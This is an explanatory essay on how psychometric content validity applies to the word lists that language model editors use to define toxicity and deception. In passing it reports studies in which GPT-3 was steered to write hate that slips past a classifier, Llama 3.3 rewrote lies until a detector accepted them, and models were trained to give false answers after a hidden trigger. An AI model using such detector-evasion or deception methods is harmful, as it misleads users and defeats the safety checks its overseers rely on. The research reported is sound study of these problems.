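# Content validity of word lists that define toxicity, deception and similar concepts in language model editing

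## Word lists in model editing and the idea of content validity

Model editing changes a trained language model's behaviour by altering chosen weights or internal activations, without retraining the whole model. To make a model produce fewer insults or mislead its users less often, an editor first has to find the parts of the network that matter for that behaviour, which are not labelled. Some methods use a list of words to search for them. The editor collects words that seem to belong to the concept, works out which internal vectors push the model towards those words, and then weakens or removes those vectors. The list therefore stands in for the concept. If a word is missing, the search may miss the part of the network behind it, and if a word does not belong, the edit can change a part that should have stayed as it was.

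Psychologists have dealt with a similar difficulty since at least the 1950s. A depression questionnaire contains a few dozen questions, which are not the same thing as depression itself. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, content validity is how well the questions cover the condition and nothing else. A word list that defines the target of an edit is a measuring instrument in the same sense, for reasons that depend on how a model turns internal vectors into words.

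### From vectors to words

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector (a long row of numbers), called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains that in the first layer this vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. By the last layer the vector holds the model's prediction of the next token. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, extracts that prediction. Multiplying a row by the final vector, number by number, and adding up the products gives the score for that row's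 token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Layers add to the residual stream through two kinds of component. Attention moves information from one token position to another. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, work on each position separately, and each contains thousands of neurons. A neuron compares the incoming vector with a pattern it acquired in training and produces a number, its activation. It then adds a vector of its own, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream. This is the neuron's value vector. A block with $n$ neurons therefore adds

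$$a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n$$

where the activations $a$ depend on the text and the value vectors $v$ do not. That makes value vectors convenient to edit. Set one to zero, and the neuron contributes nothing to any text the model processes from then on.

A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can be applied to it too. This gives every token a score that indicates whether the neuron pushes it up or down. Reading a vector by listing the tokens it raises most is called vocabulary projection. As a simplified example, suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, the vocabulary has only four tokens, and a neuron has the value vector (1, 0.5).

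| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Score from (1, 0.5) | Score from (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruel | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2 |
| nasty | (1, 2) | 2 | 2.5 |
| table | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| kind | (−2, 1) | −1.5 | 0 |

The score for "cruel" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the score for "kind" is −2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5. If the neuron's activation on some text is 0.5, it adds half of each: "cruel" gains 1.25 and "kind" loses 0.75. Softmax works with exponentials, so that gap of 2 multiplies the odds of "cruel" against "kind" by e², or about 7.4. An editor with "cruel" and "nasty" on the list would pick out this neuron at once. (Real models also rescale the final vector before they apply the unembedding matrix, so a projection is a better guide to the direction of the push than to its exact size.)

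There is a catch. The calculation treats the vector as if it travelled unchanged to the end of the model, and a vector from an early layer has many layers still ahead of it. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, rests on the same assumption and often gives unreadable results in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case it records how much each number in the final vector moves when one number in the intermediate vector moves slightly. For each layer $\ell$ the method computes

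$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over positions $t$, over $t$ itself and all later positions $t'$ in the same text, and over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an intermediate vector by $J_\ell$ replaces all the remaining layers with their average effect, and the unembedding matrix then gives token scores as before. The last column of the table shows what this can do. If the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, (1, 0.5) arrives as (0.5, 1), "nasty" overtakes "cruel", and the neuron no longer lowers "kind" at all.

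The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from what the model is doing with the concept in one particular text, but it also means that the lens can be wrong about any particular text. It also matters for word lists that the lens in its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and that its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Still, for every token in the vocabulary, the lens gives an associated direction in the residual stream at each layer, which an editor can use directly.

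### Three jobs for one list

An editor can use a word list at three points in a model edit. The first is reading the model's state, by checking whether the listed tokens score highly in a projection while the model processes text. The second is choosing what to change. The editor can rank neurons by how strongly their value vectors raise the scores of the listed tokens, or combine the tokens' directions into a single concept direction and remove it. The third is judging whether the edit worked, by counting listed words in the model's output.

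An experiment in the Anthropic paper keeps these fairly separate, using words from the lens to read the model and choose which representations to remove, and the model's behaviour to judge the result. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, and the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" in those conversations. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

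When an editor uses the same word list to choose an edit and to evaluate it, a good result means much less. We would expect lowering the scores of certain tokens to make those tokens appear less often.

The harm done by a mistake in a word list also depends on how the list is used. When the list is used for reading, a stray word unrelated to the concept causes a false alarm, which a person can usually clear up by looking at the text. When the list is used to choose what to edit, the same word can lead the edit to damage an ability the editor never meant to touch. A missing word does the most harm when the same list is also used to evaluate the result, because the count then misses whatever the edit left behind.

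### Constructs, and what it takes to cover one

In psychometrics, a construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The procedure used to measure a construct is its operationalization, which can be a poor measure of the construct. In their discussion of hunger, an experimenter may operationalize it as the time since an animal last ate. But if hunger means a need of the animal's tissues, elapsed time is a poor substitute because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent since eating.

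Cronbach and Meehl served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. To establish content validity, test makers had to define a universe of possible items and show that the test's items were a sample of it.

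Forty years later, Haynes, Richard and Kubany (1995) gave a fuller definition in *Content Validity in Psychological Assessment*. They define content validity as the degree to which the elements of an instrument are relevant to the construct and representative of it, for a particular purpose. They explain each term in the definition, and nearly every term has a counterpart in model editing.

"Elements" covers everything about the procedure that can affect the data. In a questionnaire, that includes the instructions and response format as well as the questions. In a word list, it would include how the words split into tokens, each token's weight, and the layer at which the editor reads the model. "Degree" means that content validity can be higher or lower, so nobody can simply certify a list as valid. An element is relevant if it belongs to the construct. The elements together are representative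 if they are in proportion to the construct's facets, or distinct parts.

The phrase about purpose probably matters most. A depression questionnaire may be good enough for quick screening but inadequate for planning treatment. Haynes and colleagues also discuss questions about problems that often accompany post-traumatic stress disorder but aren't part of it. These questions make an instrument less relevant for measuring the disorder's severity, but they may be appropriate in one meant to distinguish it from other diagnoses. By the same reasoning, words that are only associated with deception could be useful on a list for monitoring a model but harmful on one used to select neurons for deletion.

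Their main worked example is a questionnaire that measures whether a therapy reduces panic attacks. To cover the construct, its questions have to address the thirteen diagnostic criteria, how quickly an attack peaks, how often attacks occur, how much the person worries about them, and their consequences. The questionnaire can fail by leaving out one of these or by including questions about something else, such as depression. Even with only the right topics, it can give them the wrong proportions. If it has three questions on the fear of dying and only one on symptoms of the heart and circulation, the total score mostly tracks the fear of dying. A trial that relies on a flawed questionnaire may report a treatment effect that did not happen or miss one that did.

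An edit is much like a treatment whose effect is measured with the word list. If the list has forty words for one facet of a concept and two for another, an average over the list will mostly measure the first facet, and an edit that removes only that facet will look almost completely successful.

In the same year, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* described the two major threats to construct validity in terms that became standard. Construct underrepresentation means that the instrument is too narrow and omits important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that it is too broad, so scores depend on something other than the construct. Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment. A word list for toxicity, for example, can miss contempt expressed in polite language while including swear words that friends use affectionately.

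It can be hard to decide what counts as irrelevant. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge lower poor readers' scores for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. But those demands do no harm if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and knowledge. Messick makes a similar point about skill in communicating mathematical ideas. It might well be considered irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but US mathematics teachers count it as part of the wider construct of "mathematical power". Inspecting the items cannot settle such cases, because someone must first define what the construct includes.

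### The list as a sample

Domain sampling is the view that a test's items are a sample from a larger domain of possible items. Chatterji (2025), in *What to Assess?*, a textbook chapter on specifying constructs, illustrates it with generosity. A generous person may give often, give large amounts, or give amounts that are large relative to income. Many other observable signs are possible, and any questionnaire can include only a few, so the scores always contain some error due solely to which items were included. Test makers choose items by judgement, however, rather than at random as pollsters choose people, so there is no statistical guarantee that the items represent the domain.

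McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, points out that if the items of a test are merely listed, there is no criterion for deciding whether a further item belongs. A word list published without a definition has the same problem. McDonald also conjectures that people tend to write the best items first, and that later items belong to the domain less clearly and begin to form groups of their own. If the same holds for words, a short list written in one sitting will consist of the most obvious examples, and lengthening it will add doubtful words and new facets.

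Some domains are small enough to cover completely. McDonald's example is a test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies, which needs only nine questions. A list of the days of the week can also be complete. The domains of toxicity and deception, however, have no foreseeable limit, because people keep inventing insults and ways to mislead.

Psychologists, like computer scientists, have often made up lists without a systematic method. Haynes and colleagues reviewed 18 studies from 1993 and 1994 that introduced new coding schemes for observing behaviour in clinical work. Seven gave no information about how the researchers had chosen their codes, and only three described a systematic approach. In most cases the researchers had apparently just thought the codes up.

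### What content validity is often mistaken for

Face validity is the impression that an instrument measures what it should. Haynes and colleagues fairly treat it as one component of content validity, but the impression can be badly wrong in either direction. Cronbach and Meehl observe, for example, that a column of mercury has no face validity as a measure of hotness. People came to trust the thermometer because the mercury's expansion broadly agreed with what they felt, different observers got the same reading, and it made other regularities clearer, such as samples of one substance melting at nearly the same reading every time. The kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why it worked.

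Defenders of short word lists could compare them to the thermometer. If a model represents toxicity along a single direction, a handful of words might be enough to find it, and leaving out a thousand others would not matter. This is a serious argument, but experiments would have to show whether its premise holds for a given model and concept. People also trust the thermometer because its readings agreed with other evidence over decades. A word list would need comparable support, which would at least have to show that the direction it finds also responds to toxic text containing none of the listed words.

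An instrument is reliable if it gives the same answer when used again, or if two observers using it agree. Haynes and colleagues describe a system for observing how married couples communicate that leaves out important features of how people speak, as distinct from what they say. Observers using it may agree almost perfectly, and the results may be stable over time, but the content is still inadequate. A program that counts listed words in a fixed text returns the same number every time, so the count is perfectly reliable even if its content validity is poor.

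Predicting a criterion is another use of a test, and it does not require the test to sample the content of interest. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may predict something the employer does care about. The test can be a good predictor even though it is worthless as a sample of the job. The danger for editing is treating a word list that predicts toxicity as a sample of it. Scores on the list may predict quite well which texts human readers call toxic, simply because swearing and hostility often occur together in the collected texts. Haynes and colleagues warn that an instrument can agree strongly with a criterion because the two share something outside the construct. An edit that acts on the shared part could remove the swearing but leave the hostility, which would destroy the correlation that was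 the reason for using the list.

### Whether the idea applies to edits at all

Several psychometricians have argued that content validity is not a kind of validity. *The Meaning of Content Validity* (Fitzpatrick, 1983) examined six meanings that specialists had given the term, including how well a test's content samples its domain, how well people's responses sample the behaviour of interest, and how clearly the test maker has defined the domain. Fitzpatrick concluded that none of the six justified the name, because validity concerns the interpretation of scores. Evidence for an interpretation has to come from studying scores, and experts who inspect the items are not studying scores. Fitzpatrick proposed more modest names, such as "content representativeness" and "content relevance", and recommended dropping the old term. Messick also placed validity in the meaning of the scores rather than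 in the test, but kept content as one of six aspects of a unified construct validity.

This argument is hard to fault, but it has few practical consequences. Fitzpatrick gives the example of a spelling test for third-grade pupils, and accepts that if its words represent those the pupils have been taught, this supports the inference that their scores reflect their spelling. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, see the dispute as one about naming and expect academics to continue it indefinitely. They argue that, whatever the name, a test's content must still represent the construct and suit the test's purpose. The professional standards for testing in the United States now use the term "evidence based on test content" for one of five sources of validity evidence. The other four are response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables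 and the consequences of testing.

The useful part of the objection for model editing is that validation applies to an inference, in this case from "these tokens were suppressed" to "this concept was removed". Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing people who work with AI assistants, summarise a scheme by the measurement theorist Michael Kane that divides such inferences into steps: from a performance to a score, from the score to all similar tasks, from there to the real domain, and finally to a decision. An edit involves the same steps. The editor observes that the listed tokens scored lower on some test texts, infers that the concept's other words would too, then infers that the model no longer does what the concept describes in ordinary use, and decides that the concept is gone. Content validity bears mainly on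 the second step. The third can fail even with an excellent list, because a model can mislead a reader without using a word for misleading.

Validity theory may apply to language models as well as to people who take tests. Cronbach and Meehl wrote of attributes "of people", but Messick defined "score" in a way that does not exclude language models. He used the word for any summary of observed regularities, and included attributes of objects and institutions, such as the quality of artistic products and the dropout rate of schools.

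Evidence gathered on people does not carry over to language models. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, stresses that a model's plausible answers to a scale validated on humans do not make the scale valid for the model. Lin also presents a stricter account of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, on which a measure is valid only if the attribute really exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. By that standard, a perfectly representative list of deception words could still measure nothing if the model contains nothing that corresponds to deception, and content validity cannot rule this out. Editors can, however, alter a suspected representation directly and see how behaviour changes, which psychologists mostly cannot do.

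Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that measure what language models can do. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers explicitly treat a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. In 12% of cases, that sample came only from datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27% it came partly from such datasets. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so they reveal little about how a model copes with large numbers. Lin calls the same fault "domain undersampling", as when a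 study of moral reasoning consists entirely of trolley problems. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fits a statistical model that estimates capabilities separately from benchmark scores and accounts for both measurement error and the size of the language model.

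## Writing down what the concept covers

The first step in making a word list is to describe the concept in writing. An editor who collects words first will probably write a definition that fits them. The description can be short, but it should define the concept, name its facets and say which similar things don't count. It should also state the purpose and language of the edit, because many borderline cases depend on them.

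In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call this step systematisation. Researchers turn a broad and contested notion into an explicit construct before they build an instrument to measure it. They criticise a toxicity scorer whose makers left the construct vague.

### Toxicity

The scorer is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. For years it was the standard way to measure toxicity, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Its concept of toxicity will last longer, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published.

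Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. This definition combines the manner of a comment with its effect, but some toxic content evidently keeps readers around. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Jigsaw's instructions to the people who labelled its data also differed from the public definition. Labellers could mark a comment as toxic for being rude or for being likely to drive people away, whereas the definition requires both. A word list should cover only the manner, because whether someone leaves depends on the reader and can't be determined from a token.

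Besides the overall score, Jigsaw scores text for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Most of these can serve as facets of toxicity. An insult is an inflammatory or negative comment about a person or group, and profanity means swear words and other obscene language. An identity attack targets people for who they are, and a threat expresses an intention to hurt someone. Severe toxicity is a degree of toxicity rather than a facet. Sexually explicit language may not belong, because a sex education leaflet can be explicit without being rude.

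Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw never properly distinguished these attributes or said whether the set was complete. The attributes overlap, since a slur shouted at a stranger is profanity, an insult and an identity attack. People also struggle to tell them apart. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they differed over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. The attributes are therefore more useful for checking a word list's coverage than for sorting its words into categories.

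The description should also specify which languages the concept covers. Hartmann and colleagues report a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

### Hate without offensive words

Profanity is the only kind of toxicity that requires an offensive word. Someone can attack a group using only harmless words, for example by saying that its members were born for sport and are not much good at anything else. Researchers call this implicit hate.

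The best-known collection of implicitly toxic language is *ToxiGen*. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gathered example sentences about 13 minority groups, some benign and some subtly hateful, and had the language model GPT-3 write more like them. This produced 274,186 statements, about half of them toxic. Overall, 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs. Among the toxic statements, the share ranges from 93.9% to 99.8% depending on the group. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples in a sample as hate speech.

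For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers set GPT-3 against an existing toxicity classifier. When they wanted toxic text that the classifier would miss, they gave GPT-3 a hateful prompt and chose each next word by a score close to

$$0.5\,\log p_{\text{LM}} + 0.5\,\log p_{\text{benign}}$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability GPT-3 gives the word and $p_{\text{benign}}$ is the classifier's probability that the text so far is harmless. The first term keeps the sentence fluent and the second steers it away from whatever the classifier recognises. Often this made the text milder, but some of it stayed hateful and got past the classifier.

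ToxiGen shows that hateful text without offensive words exists in quantity and that people recognise it as hateful. It does not show how common such text is, because the researchers set out to produce it. Their comparison with ten earlier datasets doesn't answer this either, because the share of text without swear words or slurs ranged from 26.1% to 99.4% and those figures include each dataset's benign text.

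Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes models as fairly good at flagging explicit hate but much worse at flagging implicit hate, which includes stereotyping and veiled incitement. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, often misread hateful metaphors. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent cases and argues that detectors do badly partly because they treat all three alike. Newer models may well do better at this because, unlike a word list, they can use context. A word list can at most pick up a coded expression after enough people have learned what it means.

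### Offensive words without hate

It is just as easy to mistake harmless text for toxic text. Hartvigsen and colleagues quote a sentence that existing classifiers wrongly labeled toxic: "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong". Slurs can also be harmless, as when people quote them, discuss them, recall being called them or use them among friends.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how well automated systems handle reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group have adopted for their own use. They took 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. The annotators had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, and they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed. Chance and Chang compared the annotators' majority judgments with the outputs of four general language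 models and four moderation systems, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The values were between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs, and nearly all were negative for the n-word. One of the moderation systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Chance and Chang tried to fix this with a better written definition. They used ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google that reads a written policy along with the text. When they added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, the average probability of a violation that the model assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model's test score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of a possible 1, mainly because it had been flagging too much and now flagged less of everything.

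The definition therefore has to state its exclusions, but the instrument may not apply them. A word list is less likely to apply them than ShieldGemma, which processes the whole post, because a token has the same row in the unembedding matrix whoever uses it and whatever they mean. The editor has to decide whether to list the slur and accept damage to its harmless uses, or leave it off and miss its use in attacks. The choice can depend on the purpose of the edit. A customer service chatbot may never need to produce the word, while a model that helps historians or content moderators has to be able to quote it.

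### Deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) finds no definition of lying that everyone accepts. The traditional definition has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it.

On the traditional definition, a lie does not have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner still lied, although what he said was true. A checker that compares a model's statements with the facts would therefore miss some lies and count honest mistakes as lies.

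Philosophers have challenged all four conditions. Some count silence meant to mislead as lying, so they don't require a statement. Others think a true statement can be a lie if the speaker uses it to imply something false. Philosophers question the addressee condition by citing cases such as two criminals who know their phone is tapped and invent a meeting to mislead the police. The most important dispute is over whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who fears the defendant may deny everything under oath without expecting anyone in court to believe it. Many philosophers say the witness is lying and conclude that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Their opponents reply that the denial isn't a lie, or that the witness does intend to deceive.

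Deception is broader than lying in most respects. Traditionally, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deception requires that someone actually come to hold the false belief. But it does not require a false statement, or even any statement. An unmarried person can deceive others by wearing a wedding ring.

These definitions suggest five facets that a deception list would have to cover. The first is lying. The second is the misleading truth, which philosophers call a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. The third is omission, which means letting someone acquire or keep a false belief. For example, an employee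 who knows that the chief executive was forced out says nothing while a colleague reads that the reason was ill health. The fourth is concealment, which means actively keeping a truth from someone, for example by hiding part of the newspaper. The fifth is creating a false impression through actions, such as packing a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty. This last facet matters most for models that can operate a computer as well as write.

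Not everyone would count all of these as deception. Some philosophers hold that hiding the newspaper from someone only leaves that person ignorant, since no false belief has formed. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, uses "deception" for misleading truths, misleading actions and deliberate withholding, and keeps "lie" for statements the speaker believes to be false. Two model editors could therefore each publish a list of deception words and be aiming at different behaviour. Leaving out omission would be hard to justify for a model that gives advice, since a recommendation that skips a known risk can do as much harm as a false one.

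Belief and intention are awkward conditions to apply to a language model, so researchers often define deception through behaviour instead. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines a response as deceptive when it systematically misleads in the service of some objective other than giving the user an accurate picture. This definition does not mention intention, but the researchers relied on intention when they applied it. A second model read each answer together with the reasoning before it, and could flag the answer only if it found evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. Ordinary errors did not count, and neither did deceptive plans that the first model considered and rejected.

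Asad and colleagues also looked for something like the speaker's disbelief. They asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. On one set of questions, telling the Qwen model to answer falsely lowered its correctness rating by 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than it lowered the other rating. Low correctness ratings identified deceptive answers well, with detection scores of up to 0.99 for instructed deception and 0.89 for deception that nobody had requested, where 0.5 is chance. The method sometimes failed on models trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger, because some of them rated their false answers as likely to be true. The ratings are self-reports, and Asad and colleagues do not treat them as proof of an internal belief. Still, the useful evidence came from the relation between an answer and the model's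 assessment of it, and no list of words in the answer could capture that relation.

### Naming and doing

One difference between toxicity and deception matters more for word lists than any of these disputes. An insult used against another person is itself harmful, so a list of insults contains actual pieces of toxic behaviour. Words such as "lie", "trick" and "deceive" only name deceptive behaviour, and a person who is deceiving someone has good reason to avoid them. Neither Mary's reply about Valentino nor a forged invoice contains a word for deception.

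Words that name deception also appear often in honest text, such as fraud warnings, court reports, detective stories and confessions. A deception list made of these words has both of Messick's faults, because it omits most of the construct and matches a lot of text outside it.

Toxicity also has naming words, such as "racism", "insult" and "harassment". They are common in text that objects to toxic behaviour, like the sentence about child abuse and racism that the classifiers misclassified, so an editor should keep them separate from words used as insults. A few words are both, such as "liar", which names a kind of deceiver and is also an insult. If an editor puts "liar" on a deception list, the edit may weaken the model's ability to accuse people.

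There is a reasonable case for including words that name deception, such as "trick". An editor applies the list to vectors inside the model, and the score of "trick" could conceivably rise in the middle layers before the model gives a false answer, even if the model does not write the word. This needs to be tested, because the definition of deception gives no reason to assume it.

### The words that liars use

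Words that aren't about lying might also reveal that someone is lying, and a list of them would capture deception as people carry it out. Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003), in *Lying Words*, looked for such words in five studies with 287 students. In three of the studies, students argued both for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view. In the fourth, they described people they liked or disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. In the fifth, some of them took a dollar bill from a book and denied it. A computer program sorted the words of the 568 resulting texts into categories. The researchers excluded categories that reflected the subject of a text, such as religion or death, because they wanted cues that would work for any topic.

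The liars used fewer pronouns such as "I" and "she" and fewer words such as "but" and "without", which mark what a story leaves out. They used more negative emotion words and more verbs of motion. Newman and colleagues suggest that liars distance themselves from what they say, feel guilty, and have less attention to spare for complicated stories. An equation built on these categories correctly classified 61% of all the texts and 67% of those about abortion, compared with 52% for human judges on the abortion texts. Both of the equation's figures are probably too high, since the researchers had fitted it to the same texts. When they fitted it to four studies and tested it on the fifth, accuracy was 59%, 59% and 67% for the three abortion studies. It was 53% for the descriptions of friends and 48% for the theft, no better than guessing. Negative emotion words also showed the opposite pattern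 in the study of friends, where truth-tellers used more of them.

A meta-analysis by Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues (2015), *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, gave the approach some support. It combined 44 studies in which software had looked for a total of 79 cues. Liars expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events, and used fewer words for sights, sounds and other perceptions. But the overall effect was small and varied with the kind of event, the liar's motivation and several other circumstances. *On lying and being lied to*, an analysis of 242 text conversations, partly contradicts these findings. Liars in those conversations used more words for seeing and touching, and more pronouns for other people.

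The evidence is inconsistent even for the best-known cue, how often liars refer to themselves. Newman and colleagues discuss another meta-analysis, by DePaulo and colleagues, which combined 12 estimates of this cue and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. The individual estimates ranged from a large effect in one direction to a large one in the other. Newman and colleagues reply that the studies measured different things, with some counting words such as "I" and others counting sentences with the speaker as the subject. They may be right, but then the cue depends heavily on how it is measured.

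Machine learning has improved on word counts. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, cite an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 models trained to tell lies from truths. Their own experiment shows how little of a lie depends on its wording. They asked the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite statements so that a lie detector would reach the opposite verdict, while keeping the meaning and roughly the length. The model had up to ten attempts at each statement and saw the detector's response after every one. It got 90.6% of the lies accepted as true, and human raters found that its versions fitted a summary of the story as well as the originals did. (In the other direction it was hopeless, and made only 4.2% of true statements look like lies.)

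For model editing, these cues are close to useless as list entries. In people, they come from guilt and mental effort, and there is no good reason to expect the same cues in a language model. The words are also far too general, so an editor who weakened every vector that promotes "I" and "but" would damage nearly everything the model writes.

### Which facets a list can reach

In the table, "directly" means using the listed words can itself be an instance of the behaviour. "By name only" means the list can contain only words that name the behaviour, which may or may not lead the editor to the part of the model responsible for it. Rows marked "excluded" show things the written description should rule out but a list picks up anyway.

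| Concept | Facet | Can a word list reach it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Profanity | Directly | People invent new words and disguise the spelling of old ones |
| Toxicity | Insult | Directly, in part | Many insults consist of ordinary words |
| Toxicity | Identity attack | Directly, for slurs | An attack can name the group politely |
| Toxicity | Threat | In part | Veiled threats contain no violent words, and news reports contain many |
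| Toxicity | Sexually explicit language, if the editor includes it | Directly | Medical and educational texts use the same words |
| Toxicity | Implicit hate | Hardly at all | Stereotypes, sarcasm and metaphor use harmless words |
| Toxicity | Quotation, discussion and reclaimed slurs (excluded) | Picked up anyway | The tokens are the same as in an attack |
| Deception | Lying | By name only | Any sentence can be a lie, depending on what the speaker believes |
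| Deception | Misleading truths | By name only | Every word is true, and the falsehood is only implied |
| Deception | Omission | By name only | The deception consists of words that are absent |
| Deception | Concealment | By name only | "Hide" and "secret" are common in innocent text |
| Deception | False impressions through actions | By name only | The behaviour may involve no words |
| Deception | Honest talk about deception (excluded) | Picked up anyway | Warnings and accusations use the naming words most |

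## Collecting the words

After writing the description, the editor needs words for each facet. Editors can write words from memory, borrow a published lexicon, expand a few seed words, ask a language model for words, or extract them from the model they plan to edit. Domain sampling gives a way to compare these methods by the population of words each one draws on. If a facet is missing from that population, collecting more words the same way won't add it, just as making more landline calls won't help a pollster reach people who have only a mobile.

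### Writing words from memory

An editor who writes their own word list knows which concept the words should represent and can give a reason for each one. But the candidate words are only those that come to one person's mind in one sitting, which are a small part of what that person knows and vary from one sitting to the next.

In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts asked 43 people to list keywords that would find the posts about Obamacare, the US health insurance law, among 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". The participants, mostly politics undergraduates at a selective college, could look at a sample of the posts. A second version of the task concerned the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. No two people wrote the same list. The median list had 8 words for Obamacare and 7 for the bombings. Participants produced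 149 different words for Obamacare, but 66% of these appeared on only one person's list, as did 59% of the words for the bombings.

Nearly all the words were clearly relevant, so the participants had not misunderstood the topics. King and colleagues attribute the problem to how memory works. People are bad at recalling large sets of words, though very good at recognising them. For example, most people can't recall the bank password they had two changes ago but would recognise it at once. Seeing one member of a set helps people recall others, but seeing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall.

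The lists differed enough to change the results of an analysis. King and colleagues used each participant's list to retrieve posts about the bombings, then calculated the posts' average sentiment with a dictionary that scores each word −1, 0 or 1. The public reaction looked extremely negative with some lists and fairly positive with others, which had retrieved posts about community spirit. Lists for toxicity may overlap more than these did, because the most common swear words are few and familiar. Lists for deception are less likely to, because deception has no similar set of common words.

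King and colleagues propose that a computer suggest words and a person choose among them. The person supplies a small set of documents known to be about the topic and a larger set to search. Classifiers learn to tell the two sets apart, and any documents in the larger set that they assign to the small one are probably about the topic too. The program then looks for words that distinguish these likely documents from the rest. For example, a word that occurs in 5 of 10 likely documents (50%) and 15 of 50 others (30%) counts towards the topic. In a simplified test with no human involved, the top words for the Boston Marathon bombings included "prayforboston" and "victim", but the program put the bombers' surname among the words for unrelated posts, an error that a person would quickly correct.

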